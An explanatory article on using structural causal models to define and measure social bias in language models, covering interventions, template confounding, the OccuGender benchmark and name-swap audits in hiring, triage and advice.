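# Structural causal models for defining and testing bias in generative AI

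## What a structural causal model is and what it says about bias

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable, that describe how the variable's value depends on its causes and some random noise. Researchers can use the equations to work out what would change if someone set one variable to a chosen value. Epidemiologists, economists and social scientists use SCMs to separate causes from correlations. Researchers now also apply SCMs to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on request. They use SCMs to define what it means for such a system to treat people differently by race, sex, religion or another protected attribute, and to design tests that measure the difference.

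Most tests for social bias compare a system's outputs across groups, which can reveal a disparity without explaining it. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) points out that the same disparity can arise because a model uses the protected attribute directly, because the difference carries over from another attribute the model has generated, or because background characteristics are associated with the protected attribute. An SCM represents each of these possibilities separately in its equations.

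### What happens in a bias test

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) defines a generative model as a way to draw an output Y from a probability distribution p(· | x), given any input x. For a language model, x is the prompt and Y is text. Two runs on the same prompt can differ because each is a fresh draw. An operator can remove this randomness by setting the temperature, a parameter of the sampling step, to zero. Outsiders usually have what Dobriban calls black-box access, meaning they see the output but not the process that produced it. This is enough for a bias test, in which an auditor writes a prompt, the system samples text, and the auditor derives a label or score from it.

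Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a test of this kind on 14 language models at temperature zero. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real job postings. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in the candidate's name, which came from lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names. For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, the rate of yes answers was 2.12 percentage points higher for the White names. At the other end of the range, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 2024, it was 3.01 points higher for the Black names.

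### Variables, equations and noise

Okanović and colleagues write an SCM as a list of four things, ⟨V, U, F, P(U)⟩. V holds the variables that the researcher observes. U holds the noise terms, which stand for everything that affects those variables and that the researcher has left out. F holds one function for each variable in V, so that

Vᵢ ← fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ),

where the parents are the other variables that enter the equation. P(U) is the probability distribution of the noise. One complete set of noise values is a "unit", which in practice means one individual or one run of the system.

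The left-pointing arrow in an SCM's equations means that the right side determines the left. If a disease x produces a symptom y, the ordinary equation y = βx + u can be solved for x, as though symptoms produced diseases. An SCM rules out that reading. Its diagram shows the direction with an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's equation. A dashed two-headed arrow connects variables whose noise terms depend on each other. As the computer scientist Judea Pearl stressed in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), the missing arrows express the model's assumptions, because omitting an arrow claims that the influence is zero, while including one only allows for an influence of some size.

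A small invented example will do for most of what follows. A language model scores résumés, and there are four variables:

- G, the applicant's racial group, 0 or 1, with half of the applicants in each;
- N, the name on the résumé, 0 if it is typical of group 0 and 1 if it is typical of group 1;
- E, years of work experience;
- S, the score, in points.

Nine applicants in ten have a name typical of their own group, and the tenth has a name typical of the other. The remaining equations are

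E = 8 − 2G + U_E
S = 50 + 4E − 3N + U_S,

with noise that averages zero and is independent from one equation to the next. The diagram has four arrows: G → N, G → E, N → S and E → S. There is none from G to S, since the language model receives a page of text and never meets the applicant. There is none from N to E either, because a different name at the top of the page leaves the years of experience below it as they were. The equation for S stands in for the language model, with U_S as its sampling noise. The other equations describe the society that the applicants come from.

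A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and the outcome. If the question is how the name (N) affects the score, G is a confounder because it influences both the name and, through experience (E), the score. A mediator lies on a path from the cause to the outcome. If the supposed cause is G, then E and N are both mediators. Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator depends on the question and on the arrows. Pearl argues that no purely statistical definition of a confounder can work. The usual statistical definition, a variable associated with both the cause and the outcome, also fits mediators.

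### Setting a variable

An intervention, written do(N = 1), replaces the equation for N with the constant 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from G to N. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the flame directly, which affects how the meat cooks but doesn't move the gas knob.

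The procedure assumes that the other equations stay the same after the change. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that this assumption can fail, for instance when a treatment changes how patients behave or report their symptoms. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can set race or gender without also setting something else.

A potential outcome, written Y_x(u), is the value that the outcome Y would have had for unit u if X had been x. Every applicant in the example has two potential scores, one for each name. Wang and colleagues describe the fundamental problem of causal inference as the impossibility of observing both potential outcomes for the same individual, since a person who took a drug did not also go without it. This problem is easier to handle when auditing a language model, because the auditor can resubmit the same résumé with a different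 name.

In the 1990s, Pearl combined these pieces from earlier work. The geneticist Sewall Wright had combined equations with arrows in the 1920s, and economists from Trygve Haavelmo onwards had treated equations as mechanisms that one could alter. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin had developed potential outcomes separately. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defined the causal effect of a variable X as the distribution that results from deleting the equation for X and setting X to a constant x, an operation first written set(X = x) and later do(x). Pearl derived potential outcomes from the equations, whereas Neyman and Rubin had started with potential outcomes.

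### Three questions about one name

*What score goes with a name?* The answer compares the average score of applicants with N = 1, written E[S | N = 1], with the average for those with N = 0, written E[S | N = 0]. Nine in ten applicants with N = 1 belong to group 1, so their average experience is 8 − 2 × 0.9 = 6.2 years and their average score is 50 + 24.8 − 3 = 71.8. Those with N = 0 average 7.8 years and 81.2 points. The gap is 9.4 points, which can be computed from a spreadsheet of applicants and scores.

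*What happens to the score if someone sets the name?* Under do(N = 1), every résumé gets the name typical of group 1, whoever wrote it. Average experience is 7 years, the average for all applicants, and the average score is 75. Under do(N = 0), the average score is 78. The name therefore accounts for 3 points of the first gap, and the other 6.4 points reflect the difference in experience between applicants with the two names.

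*What would this applicant have scored under another name?* This question is about an outcome that has already occurred. Suppose an applicant with N = 1 and six years of experience scored 73. The equation without noise gives 71, so the noise in this run was +2. Keeping that noise and changing the name gives 76. If the employer interviews everyone at 75 or above, this applicant missed an interview because of the name. Another applicant with the same name and experience might have scored 79, or 82 with the other name, and would get an interview either way. The average effect of 3 points is the same for both applicants, so it can't be used to identify which of them missed an interview because of the name.

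Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie call these three levels of question the ladder of causation: association, intervention and counterfactual. Intervention and counterfactual questions are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet that pays $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. Before the flip, calling heads rather than tails has an effect of zero on average. Once the player has called heads and lost, the effect of that call is $10,000, because calling tails would have won.

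For a language model, the answer to the third question depends on how the model samples each token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature zero, sampling involves no randomness, so running the model again with the other name gives the answer. At higher temperatures, the researcher needs an equation for the sampling itself. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) provides one by treating each token as a fixed function of the model's probabilities and random numbers called Gumbel noise. To find out what the text would have been, the researcher keeps the random numbers and changes the prompt. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and it samples "yes". If another name raises the probability of "yes" to 0.7, the same random numbers are certain to produce "yes" again.

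That certainty comes from the choice of mechanism. Suppose the noise is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the first name gets a "yes" whenever the number is below 0.6. One possible rule gives the second name a "yes" whenever the number is below 0.7, so nobody who had a "yes" loses it. Another gives the second name a "yes" whenever the number is above 0.3. The probability is 0.7 under both rules, but under the second, half of those who had a "yes" would lose it. No amount of sampled text can show which rule is correct, so any statement about what one applicant would have received from a randomly sampling model depends on an assumption about the noise. The second question needs no such assumption, because its answer is a rise of 10 percentage points under either rule.

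### The bias effect

The bias effect of a protected attribute, a cue that conveys it or a stereotype is a contrast between two interventions. With C for whatever the auditor sets, and Y for the label or score, the usual form is

E[Y | do(C = c₁)] − E[Y | do(C = c₀)].

In the résumé example it is −3 points. A ratio would work as well as a difference, and so would a comparison of the two whole distributions, which might show a change in spread even when the averages are the same. The number is specific to the system, its settings and the collection of prompts. It measures the difference but does not establish whether the difference is unfair.

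The gaps that Gao and colleagues report are bias effects in this sense, with the candidate's name as C. Because each model was deterministic, their data also show how often changing the name changed the answer, which the average effect does not. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer to both profiles in most pairs. In 953 pairs only the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024 pairs, is the 2.12-point gap. A model could have a bias effect of zero and still change its answer on thousands of résumés if the changes cancel out.

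C and Y can represent things other than a name and a decision about a person. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether stereotypes make language models misread a text. Here C is the "bias state" B of a short passage, which can agree with a stereotype (Pro), contradict it (Anti) or have nothing to do with it. Y is 1 if the model answers a question about the passage wrongly and 0 otherwise. For a single passage, the outcome under do(B = Pro) minus the outcome under do(B = Anti) is therefore 1, 0 or −1.

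### What an auditor controls

An auditor who writes the prompts has an advantage over most people who study discrimination, because the test résumé has no real applicant whose background could influence both the name and the experience. The auditor also decides which name goes on each résumé. Running every résumé once with each name removes the arrow from G to N.

A test can still be confounded when its designer writes the prompts. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022) describes a test in which a language model fills in a gendered word after a stereotyped trait such as "confident" or "afraid". If the designer has a woman in mind when choosing the trait and also writes "she" into the sentence, the designer's intention is a confounder, and the model may be responding to the pronoun instead of the trait. Setting the trait independently of the rest of the sentence avoids this problem.

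Also, the auditor sets only text. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another study of names on résumés, uses its race and gender labels as shorthand for what names signal and makes no claim about anyone's true demographics. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, add that every edit to a prompt changes some wording along with the attribute, so the effect of the attribute alone is not well defined until the auditor specifies the edit.

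Causal assumptions about society are harder to test. In the résumé example, moving an applicant from group 0 to group 1 lowers the expected score by 10.4 points, of which 8 come through two fewer years of experience and 2.4 through the name. That figure depends on the arrow G → E. Another analyst might assume that group membership does not affect experience and that the region a family comes from affects both. The applicants' records would look the same, but the effect of group on score would be 2.4 points. Pearl's rule is that every causal conclusion from observational data rests on some causal assumption that such data cannot test, and here that assumption changes the estimated effect by 8 points. The effect of setting the name is 3 points under either assumption.

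The assumptions are harder to avoid when the system writes the biography itself. In an example from Okanović and colleagues, an analyst gives a language model a person's age and sex and asks for a story that includes education, employment and salary. The analyst can change the sex in the prompt and measure the change in salary without assuming anything about society. But to separate the direct effect of sex on salary from the indirect effect through education, the analyst needs a causal diagram in which education comes before salary. Plečko (2026) adds in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a generative model has its own version of each equation, including the one for how sex affects education, and that this version may differ from the real-world one.

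## What correlational audits measure and what an intervention adds

A correlational audit compares a system's outputs across groups without separating the possible sources of the difference. In the résumé example, it would find the gap of 9.4 points, while an intervention on the name would yield 3. The purpose of the audit determines which figure the auditor needs, and a careless test design can produce a number that matches neither.

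### Group gaps and association scores

The simplest correlational result is a gap between two groups in some rate or average. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested language models on emergency triage, where a nurse sorts patients into five levels of urgency. One of their measures is

|P(level 1 or 2 | female) − P(level 1 or 2 | male)|,

where levels 1 and 2 are the most urgent. This is known as the demographic parity difference. Anyone with a list of outputs and group labels can compute it, and the same subtraction works for salaries, refusals or the tone of a text.

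Association scores are suited to models that have not made decisions about people. StereoSet, which Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy published in 2021, gives a language model a context and several continuations, including one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The score is the percentage of items for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped continuation than to the contradicting one, so 50 is neutral. CrowS-Pairs, from 2020, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences and measures how often the model rates the more stereotyping sentence as more likely.

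A StereoSet score of 60 shows a preference but not what in the sentences produced it. CrowS-Pairs is closer to an experiment, because the two sentences in a pair differ mainly in the words for the group. But if a model assigns "he" a higher probability than "she" regardless of the sentence, its score will still be higher or lower depending on which word the stereotyping sentences contain.

### How a template can distort the comparison

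A template is the fixed wording into which a test designer inserts a job, a name or a trait. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a language model associates women more strongly with nurses than with firefighters. Each prompt mentions one of the two jobs, and the designer records the probability that the model continues with "she". There are two templates, a neutral one and one with feminine-coded wording that makes "she" more probable for either job. The designer, perhaps without noticing, uses the feminine-coded one mostly for nurses.

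| Job | P("she"), neutral template | P("she"), feminine-coded template | Share of prompts in the feminine-coded template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.6 | 0.9 | 80% |
| Firefighter | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20% |

The average probability for nurse prompts is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and for firefighter prompts it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the observed gap is 0.58. But in either template, replacing "firefighter" with "nurse" raises the probability by only 0.40. The remaining 0.18 (0.6 × 0.3) comes from the templates, because nurse prompts use the feminine-coded wording 60 percentage points more often and that wording raises the probability by 0.3. If the template proportions were reversed, the gap would be 0.22, so uneven template use can hide an association as well as exaggerate it. Running more prompts in the original proportions would estimate the 0.58 gap more precisely but wouldn't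 bring it closer to 0.40.

Yuen Chen and colleagues analyse this problem in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (final version 2025), using a diagram with four variables: S, the stereotype (here the job); T, the template; G, the gender word that the model produces; and C, the designer's intention. (S and G stood for other things in the résumé example.) Arrows run from C to both S and T, and from both S and T to G. The job influences the gender word through S → G. The path S ← C → T → G adds an association between the job and the gender word that the job does not cause.

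The observed probability of a gender word, given a job s, averages over the templates that the designer actually used for that job:

P(G | s) = Σₜ P(G | s, t) P(t | s).

Under an intervention on the job, the same rule of probability gives

P(G | do(s)) = Σₜ P(G | do(s), t) P(t | do(s)).

Both terms on the right can be simplified. Setting the job deletes the arrow from C to S and leaves the equation for the template alone, so P(t | do(s)) is just P(t), the share of all prompts that have template t. And once the job and the template are both known, the designer's reasons for choosing the job make no difference to the model's answer, so P(G | do(s), t) equals P(G | s, t). The result is the adjustment formula:

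P(G | do(s)) = Σₜ P(G | s, t) P(t).

If the example has the same number of prompts for each job, each template is used in half of all prompts. The formula then gives 0.75 for nurses and 0.35 for firefighters, a gap of 0.40.

The two sums differ only in their weights, P(t | s) for the observed probability and P(t) for the interventional one. Chen and colleagues swap these weights in their first two equations. Under their equations, the observed gap in the example would be 0.40 and the causal gap 0.58. The slip does not affect their results, because their benchmark makes the two sets of weights equal.

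Adjustment also requires every job to occur with every template that has a positive weight, a condition called overlap or positivity. If all nurse prompts used the feminine-coded template and all firefighter prompts the neutral one, the designer would see 0.9 and 0.2 and have no data for the other two combinations. Either the job or the template could then account for the whole difference of 0.7. StereoSet has this problem. In its item mentioned earlier, the traits "confident" and "afraid" are a pair that occurs with only one sentence, so reweighting the existing items cannot separate the traits from the sentence. An auditor with access to the model can still write and run the missing prompts, which amounts to a new experiment.

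### OccuGender

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, OccuGender, to pair every one of 40 jobs with every one of 50 templates, which makes 2,000 prompts for each model. Independence of job and template is one of five properties they say any bias benchmark should have.

Another requirement is objective labels. Many benchmarks rely on paid annotators to decide what counts as a stereotype, and annotators disagree. OccuGender instead uses 2021 employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It covers 20 jobs held mostly by women (89.2% on average) and 20 held mostly by men (94.4%). The model should also have few possible answers. A handful of words cover gender, but there are many ways to say that someone was a soldier, and a score that depends on one of them is noisy. OccuGender therefore supplies the job and lets the model fill in the gender.

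The remaining two requirements concern coverage. A benchmark should include both explicit bias, where the model states an association, and implicit bias, where the model writes as though the association held. Half of OccuGender's templates prompt the model to picture a worker and name the person's gender in one word. The other half prompt it for an anecdote, such as one about the last time the speaker met a plumber, and the pronoun that follows gives the gender. A benchmark should also include more than two gender labels. Chen and colleagues use male, female and a "diverse" category that contains "non-binary" and "they". For each category, they add up the probabilities of all its expressions and divide by the total for the three categories, which leaves out any probability the model gives to other words.

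They judged six earlier benchmarks by the same standards. StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, SeeGULL and WinoQueer failed on independence. WinoBias and Winogender passed on independence but had other faults, such as subjective labels and the lack of non-binary genders.

The ten models are small open models from 2023 and 2024. Five are base models, trained only to continue text, and the other five are the same models after their developers trained them further to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of "male" predictions for each of the two sets of jobs. Subtracting one published percentage from the other gives the bias effect of switching from one set of jobs to the other.

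| Model | Explicit: men's jobs | Explicit: women's jobs | Gap | Implicit: men's jobs | Implicit: women's jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.5 | 45.2 | 28.3 | 89.6 | 37.0 | 52.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 91.3 | 26.4 | 64.9 | 81.4 | 26.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 84.4 | 44.2 | 40.2 | 87.0 | 40.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.2 | 8.3 | 87.9 | 80.8 | 10.6 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1 | 16.4 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 29.9 | 57.3 |
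| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 86.1 | 6.2 | 79.9 | 88.7 | 12.5 | 76.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 91.2 | 26.7 | 64.5 | 86.5 | 25.3 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 100.0 | 15.9 | 84.1 | 94.0 | 4.6 | 89.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.9 | 13.0 | 85.9 | 94.0 | 32.4 | 61.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 88.5 | 6.1 | 82.4 | 73.0 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

All ten models associate the jobs with the gender that dominates them, by at least 28 points. Chen and colleagues stress that the models predict men for men's jobs more firmly than they predict women for women's jobs. (They give 84.4% as the lowest explicit figure for men's jobs, but their table lists 73.5% for Llama-2-7B.) Part of this asymmetry may have little to do with the jobs. Llama-2-7B answered "male" 45.2% of the time even for women's jobs, which suggests a general lean towards "male", and subtraction removes such a lean.

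Instruction training widened the gap in eight of the ten comparisons, all except the explicit questions for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Instruction training also made "diverse" answers more common in several models. Their share rose from 0.1% to 11.4% for Gemma-2-9B on explicit questions about men's jobs.

The wording of both the templates and the requests to avoid bias affected the results. In early trials, templates in which the worker actively did something, such as giving advice, produced more male pronouns. The arrow from T to G represents this effect. In a smaller experiment with ten templates, Llama-3-8B-Instruct predicted "male" for men's jobs on 97.8% of explicit questions. After a reminder that many women and non-binary people work in jobs associated with men, it still did so on 91.5%. An instruction to assume equal representation in every profession, and to write about all genders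 with equal probability, reduced this to 16.4%.

OccuGender pairs each job with each template, so it identifies the effect of writing "firefighter" instead of "nurse", averaged over its templates. It does not establish that the model is responding to the profession's gender balance, because the 20 jobs held mostly by men also differ from the 20 held mostly by women in pay, setting and much else. Chen and colleagues also do not say how an unbiased model would answer. It could give equal probabilities for men and women or use neutral words, depending on the purpose.

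The test also starts with an occupation and measures which gender word the model uses when the prompt doesn't state a gender. A hiring or triage test sets the gender and measures how the model treats the person. Neither result implies the other. A model that writes "she" for every nurse might score male and female nurses' résumés identically, while a model that always writes "they" might give the women lower scores.

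### Whether the causal model adds anything

When every job appears equally often with every template, P(t | s) equals P(t), so the observed and interventional probabilities are the same. An auditor could compute the same averages from OccuGender's data without a causal diagram. A well-designed audit is already an experiment, and researchers crossed experimental conditions long before anyone applied structural causal models to text generators.

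Other bias tests support that view. WinoBias and Winogender, both from 2018, meet the independence requirement. Dobriban describes a test that Kotek and colleagues published in 2023, in which a doctor calls a nurse "because he was late" and the model has to say who was late. The researchers changed "he" to "she" and measured how much more probable the answer "nurse" became. An improved version also swapped the positions of the doctor and the nurse, so that word order could not explain the result. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) shows in one line of algebra that, without sampling noise, changing one input and keeping the rest fixed gives that input's effect directly, without a diagram.

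The diagram still shows the designer which choices need crossing. The fault in a benchmark like StereoSet is easy to miss because each item looks reasonable, and the problem is how traits and sentences are paired across the whole collection. The adjustment formula also applies to data that nobody designed. Suppose a company wants to check its chatbot using logs of real conversations. People who ask about nurses may write differently from people who ask about firefighters, and the company can't assign the wording of conversations that have already happened. If it can classify the wording, and each kind occurs with both jobs, it can reweight the logs. Any difference in wording that the classification misses will remain in the estimate.

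How much template confounding matters depends on how much the template changes the answer and how unevenly the templates are distributed across groups, the two factors multiplied in the example (0.6 × 0.3). There is good recent evidence that the template changes the answer. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models on five equivalent wordings of each question and found that 17.1% of their yes-or-no selections changed at least once. Some of this variation was random. Across three runs, 10.5% of selections changed when the wording varied, and 6.3% changed when the prompt stayed the same. Each model's overall bias score moved by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

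*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined reward models, which score candidate answers while another model is in training. Switching templates changed between 13% and 23% of the choices between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped StereoSet sentence, and it reversed the overall preference of two of the five models. Rewording can also affect which questions a model answers. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, GPT-6 Luna refused 10% of requests to rate the intelligence associated with a place under the original wording, and 61% when the rating scale was reversed. A bias score calculated from the answered questions would then cover quite different sets of places under the two wordings.

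There is less evidence on the other quantity. Chen and colleagues show that traits and sentences are correlated in StereoSet, but they do not estimate how much its scores would change if every trait were paired with every sentence. The stable rankings in *BiAxisBias* suggest that a benchmark without this pairing may still rank models sensibly when all of them get the same prompts, although its estimates of the size of the bias are less trustworthy than its rankings.

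Correlational audits don't require agreement on a causal diagram, which is an advantage when its arrows are in dispute. They also detect disparities whatever the source, including sources the auditor hasn't thought of. Okanović and colleagues want to go well beyond such comparisons but call them a useful starting point for detecting disparities. An employer should know about the whole gap in its résumé scores, even if changing the names would close only part of it.

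### Both tests on the same models

Two studies from 2026 allow a direct comparison of the approaches. Young and Matthews copied each of 9,346 emergency records, changing the patient's gender and first name but not the clinical details. Five models assigned an urgency level to both versions. Every model passed the group-gap test, as the largest demographic parity difference was 0.024 and the study had set a limit of 0.05 in advance. Yet changing the patient's gender and name changed the urgency level in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. For DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the 0.024 gap, the female version received the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male version among the pairs whose levels differed.

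The extent to which this contrast is between correlation and intervention depends on which records the group gap includes. If it includes only the original patients, the gap is correlational, and differences between real men and women may have masked the label's effect. If it also includes the twins, the women and men have the same clinical details, so the gap is already an average causal effect. It would then look small because it counts only changes that cross the line between levels 2 and 3, and because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

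The high rates of change also call for caution. Young and Matthews repeated the test after removing name, age and gender and making the pronouns neutral, which should make both versions of a record identical. Nemotron-3-Super still gave different levels in 63.5% of pairs, compared with 43.8% when gender was visible, so the 43.8% is very weak evidence of a gender effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer about as often with gender hidden (11.9%) as with gender visible (12.0%), but the changes no longer went against women more often than men. The evidence of bias in that model is therefore the direction of the changes rather than their number.

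When Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of its answers, and paraphrasing a sentence altered 14.1%. An intervention shows that an edit changed the output, but attributing the change to gender requires a comparison with edits that should not matter. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues replace the same number of tokens in each version of a text in their Bias Intervention Dataset.

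Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) designed the study in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* to find out where a gap comes from. They examined how language models turn the technical explanation of an automated decision into prose for the person affected, an increasingly common use. The technical explanations came from SHAP, a method that calculates how far each input pushed a prediction up or down. The researchers gave five language models the profiles of people whom a prediction system had turned down for credit, promotion or law school, or had assigned to remedial classes, along with the three most influential inputs for each. They generated explanations with the protected attributes shown, withheld and swapped.

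One gap between age groups came from differences in work experience, not from the age label. For Saudi employees denied a promotion, GPT-4o-mini correctly stated whether the most important input had counted for or against them in 34% of cases for those aged 21 to 30, and in 67% of cases for older employees. Relabelling the young employees as older barely changed their figure, which went from 34% to 32%. Having one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. In the younger group, 69% had that much experience, compared with 16% of the older group. An auditor who only swapped the age label would have found no effect of age and missed that the young employees received false explanations twice as often.

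Another gap came entirely from the sex label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote less positive explanations for boys than for girls, with average sentiment of 0.37 and 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average from 0.44 to 0.36, and the difference disappeared when the prompt did not mention sex. A group comparison would have detected both gaps but not shown that they had different causes.

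The remedy depends on this distinction. Withholding sex removed the difference in tone between boys and girls. But withholding the protected attributes from GPT-4o-mini made some of its explanations worse, because it then invented more facts about the Saudi employees. The share of correctly stated values fell from 95.6% to 84.2% for women. Using a more accurate model reduced such errors. Only the two most expensive models in the study showed no significant difference between groups, and only when the protected attributes were withheld. With 100 people in each dataset, Van den Bulck and colleagues could not rule out smaller differences.

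## Which variable a bias test changes

"Race affected the output" can refer to several experiments. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens changed the word for a person's sex or age, while Gao and colleagues changed a name. Other auditors rewrite a message in another dialect, swap one country for another or edit a face in a photograph. Each of these tests uses a different variable as C in the formula for the bias effect, and a model's output may change in one test but not in another.

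| What the auditor sets | Example | What the auditor reads off | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit label | "White applicant" becomes "Black applicant" | A decision, score or piece of advice | The model responds to the stated category |
| A cue | A different first name, or the same request in another dialect | The same | The model responds to the cue, including anything else it suggests |
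| A named entity | Sweden becomes Algeria | The model's classification of a text | The model relies on its associations with the entity |
| A stereotype | "Firefighter" becomes "nurse" | The gender word that the model adds | The model has learned the association |
| A word in an image prompt | "Athlete" becomes "South Asian athlete" | Gender, age or clothing in the generated pictures | The image generator links the two attributes |
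| A photograph | The same scene with a different face | A choice, diagnosis or suggested salary | The model responds to the features that the editing software changed |

### Names on résumés

Name tests follow an experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with distinctively Black or White names assigned at random. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment as an intervention on names. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap that Gao and colleagues put at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. A larger experiment from 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

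GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point preference for White names was therefore similar in size to that of human employers. Of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected the original bias in later training, but their data show only that the direction changed.

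Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no effect of names. They combined 40 names with 12 profiles each from hiring, lending and medical triage, and had five recent models rate the profiles, make yes-or-no decisions and rank four candidates at a time. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rate between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2). That interval excludes an average gap as large as the 1.04 points that Gao and colleagues found for Qwen3.5-397B, which both studies tested, but one of the five models could still have a gap that large.

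The two studies used different profiles, names and instructions, any of which could explain the disagreement. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names, and the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 positions. Other results are also mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which models gave higher scores to women's names and lower scores to Black men's names. It also cites two studies from India. In one, models shortlisted more candidates with dominant-caste names, but in the other, changing the names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

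Changing the name also leaves the rest of the résumé as it was. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine models inferred demographic identity from the prose of résumés that contained no identifying details. If the prose already suggests one group, a name typical of another may give the model conflicting signals.

### How far labels and cues disagree

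*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) compared labels and cues directly, using 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked three models for advice on health, salaries or the law, in situations where the right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender. The researchers conveyed the user's identity in four ways: a note with the user's name, a note such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation with a user from the group, or (for race only) a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English.

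In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two ways of conveying race produced gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. An auditor who used only one of the methods would have disagreed with the majority direction 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect and earlier conversations caused most of the disagreement, and names caused little.

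Tonneau and colleagues also measured how much each cue changed the answer to each prompt, compared with no cue. The changes from names and from labels had a correlation of 0.84, while the changes from dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with those from the other methods. Name lists from different sources produced changes with a correlation of 0.99, although the lists had few names in common. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which explicit and implicit attributes gave similar results. The correlation for names fits that finding better than the one for dialect does.

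Black and White versions of the same cue produced highly correlated changes (0.98), but the model may still have treated the groups unequally, because a correlation doesn't measure constant differences. If a model suggested $1,000 less to every Black user than to an otherwise identical White user, the correlation would be 1.

One reason for the disagreement is that models often fail to connect a cue with a group. When Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of prompts that labelled the user as Black, but for only 8.6% to 35.6% of those with a Black name, depending on the list of names. The figure was 9.7% for dialect and below 2% for earlier conversations. If race affects the advice only when the model recognises it, and these guesses measure recognition, a 3-point effect of the label would shrink to between 0.3 and 1.1 points in a name test.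 Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure recognition, so some of their null results may reflect the models' failure to connect the names with a group.

The other reason is that a cue also changes other things about the request. Translation into African American Vernacular English lowered the request's reading level, and adding an earlier conversation raised it. The model OLMo-2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. Depending on the kind of advice, OLMo-2's average result for the dialect version was between 0.92 and 1.08 times its average for the standard English version. Here the auditor changed the wording of the request, and the model may be responding to that wording without inferring anything about race.

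Tonneau and colleagues found that the race a model guessed predicted its answers better than the race the cue was meant to convey. This is a correlation, because they did not set the model's guess, and a feature of the prompt could influence both the guess and the answers.

### When the model has to work out the group

A label avoids the recognition problem, but the model may detect from it that the prompt is a fairness test. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tried to separate these two effects by hiding the label in a logic puzzle. They used 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two options, one of them better for a person in the story. In one version, the prompt listed the gender and race of four people (the study counts "Muslim" as a race). In another, the model had to deduce the same facts from clues such as "A and C have the same race". The model then chose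 an option, assuming that one of the four was the person in the story.

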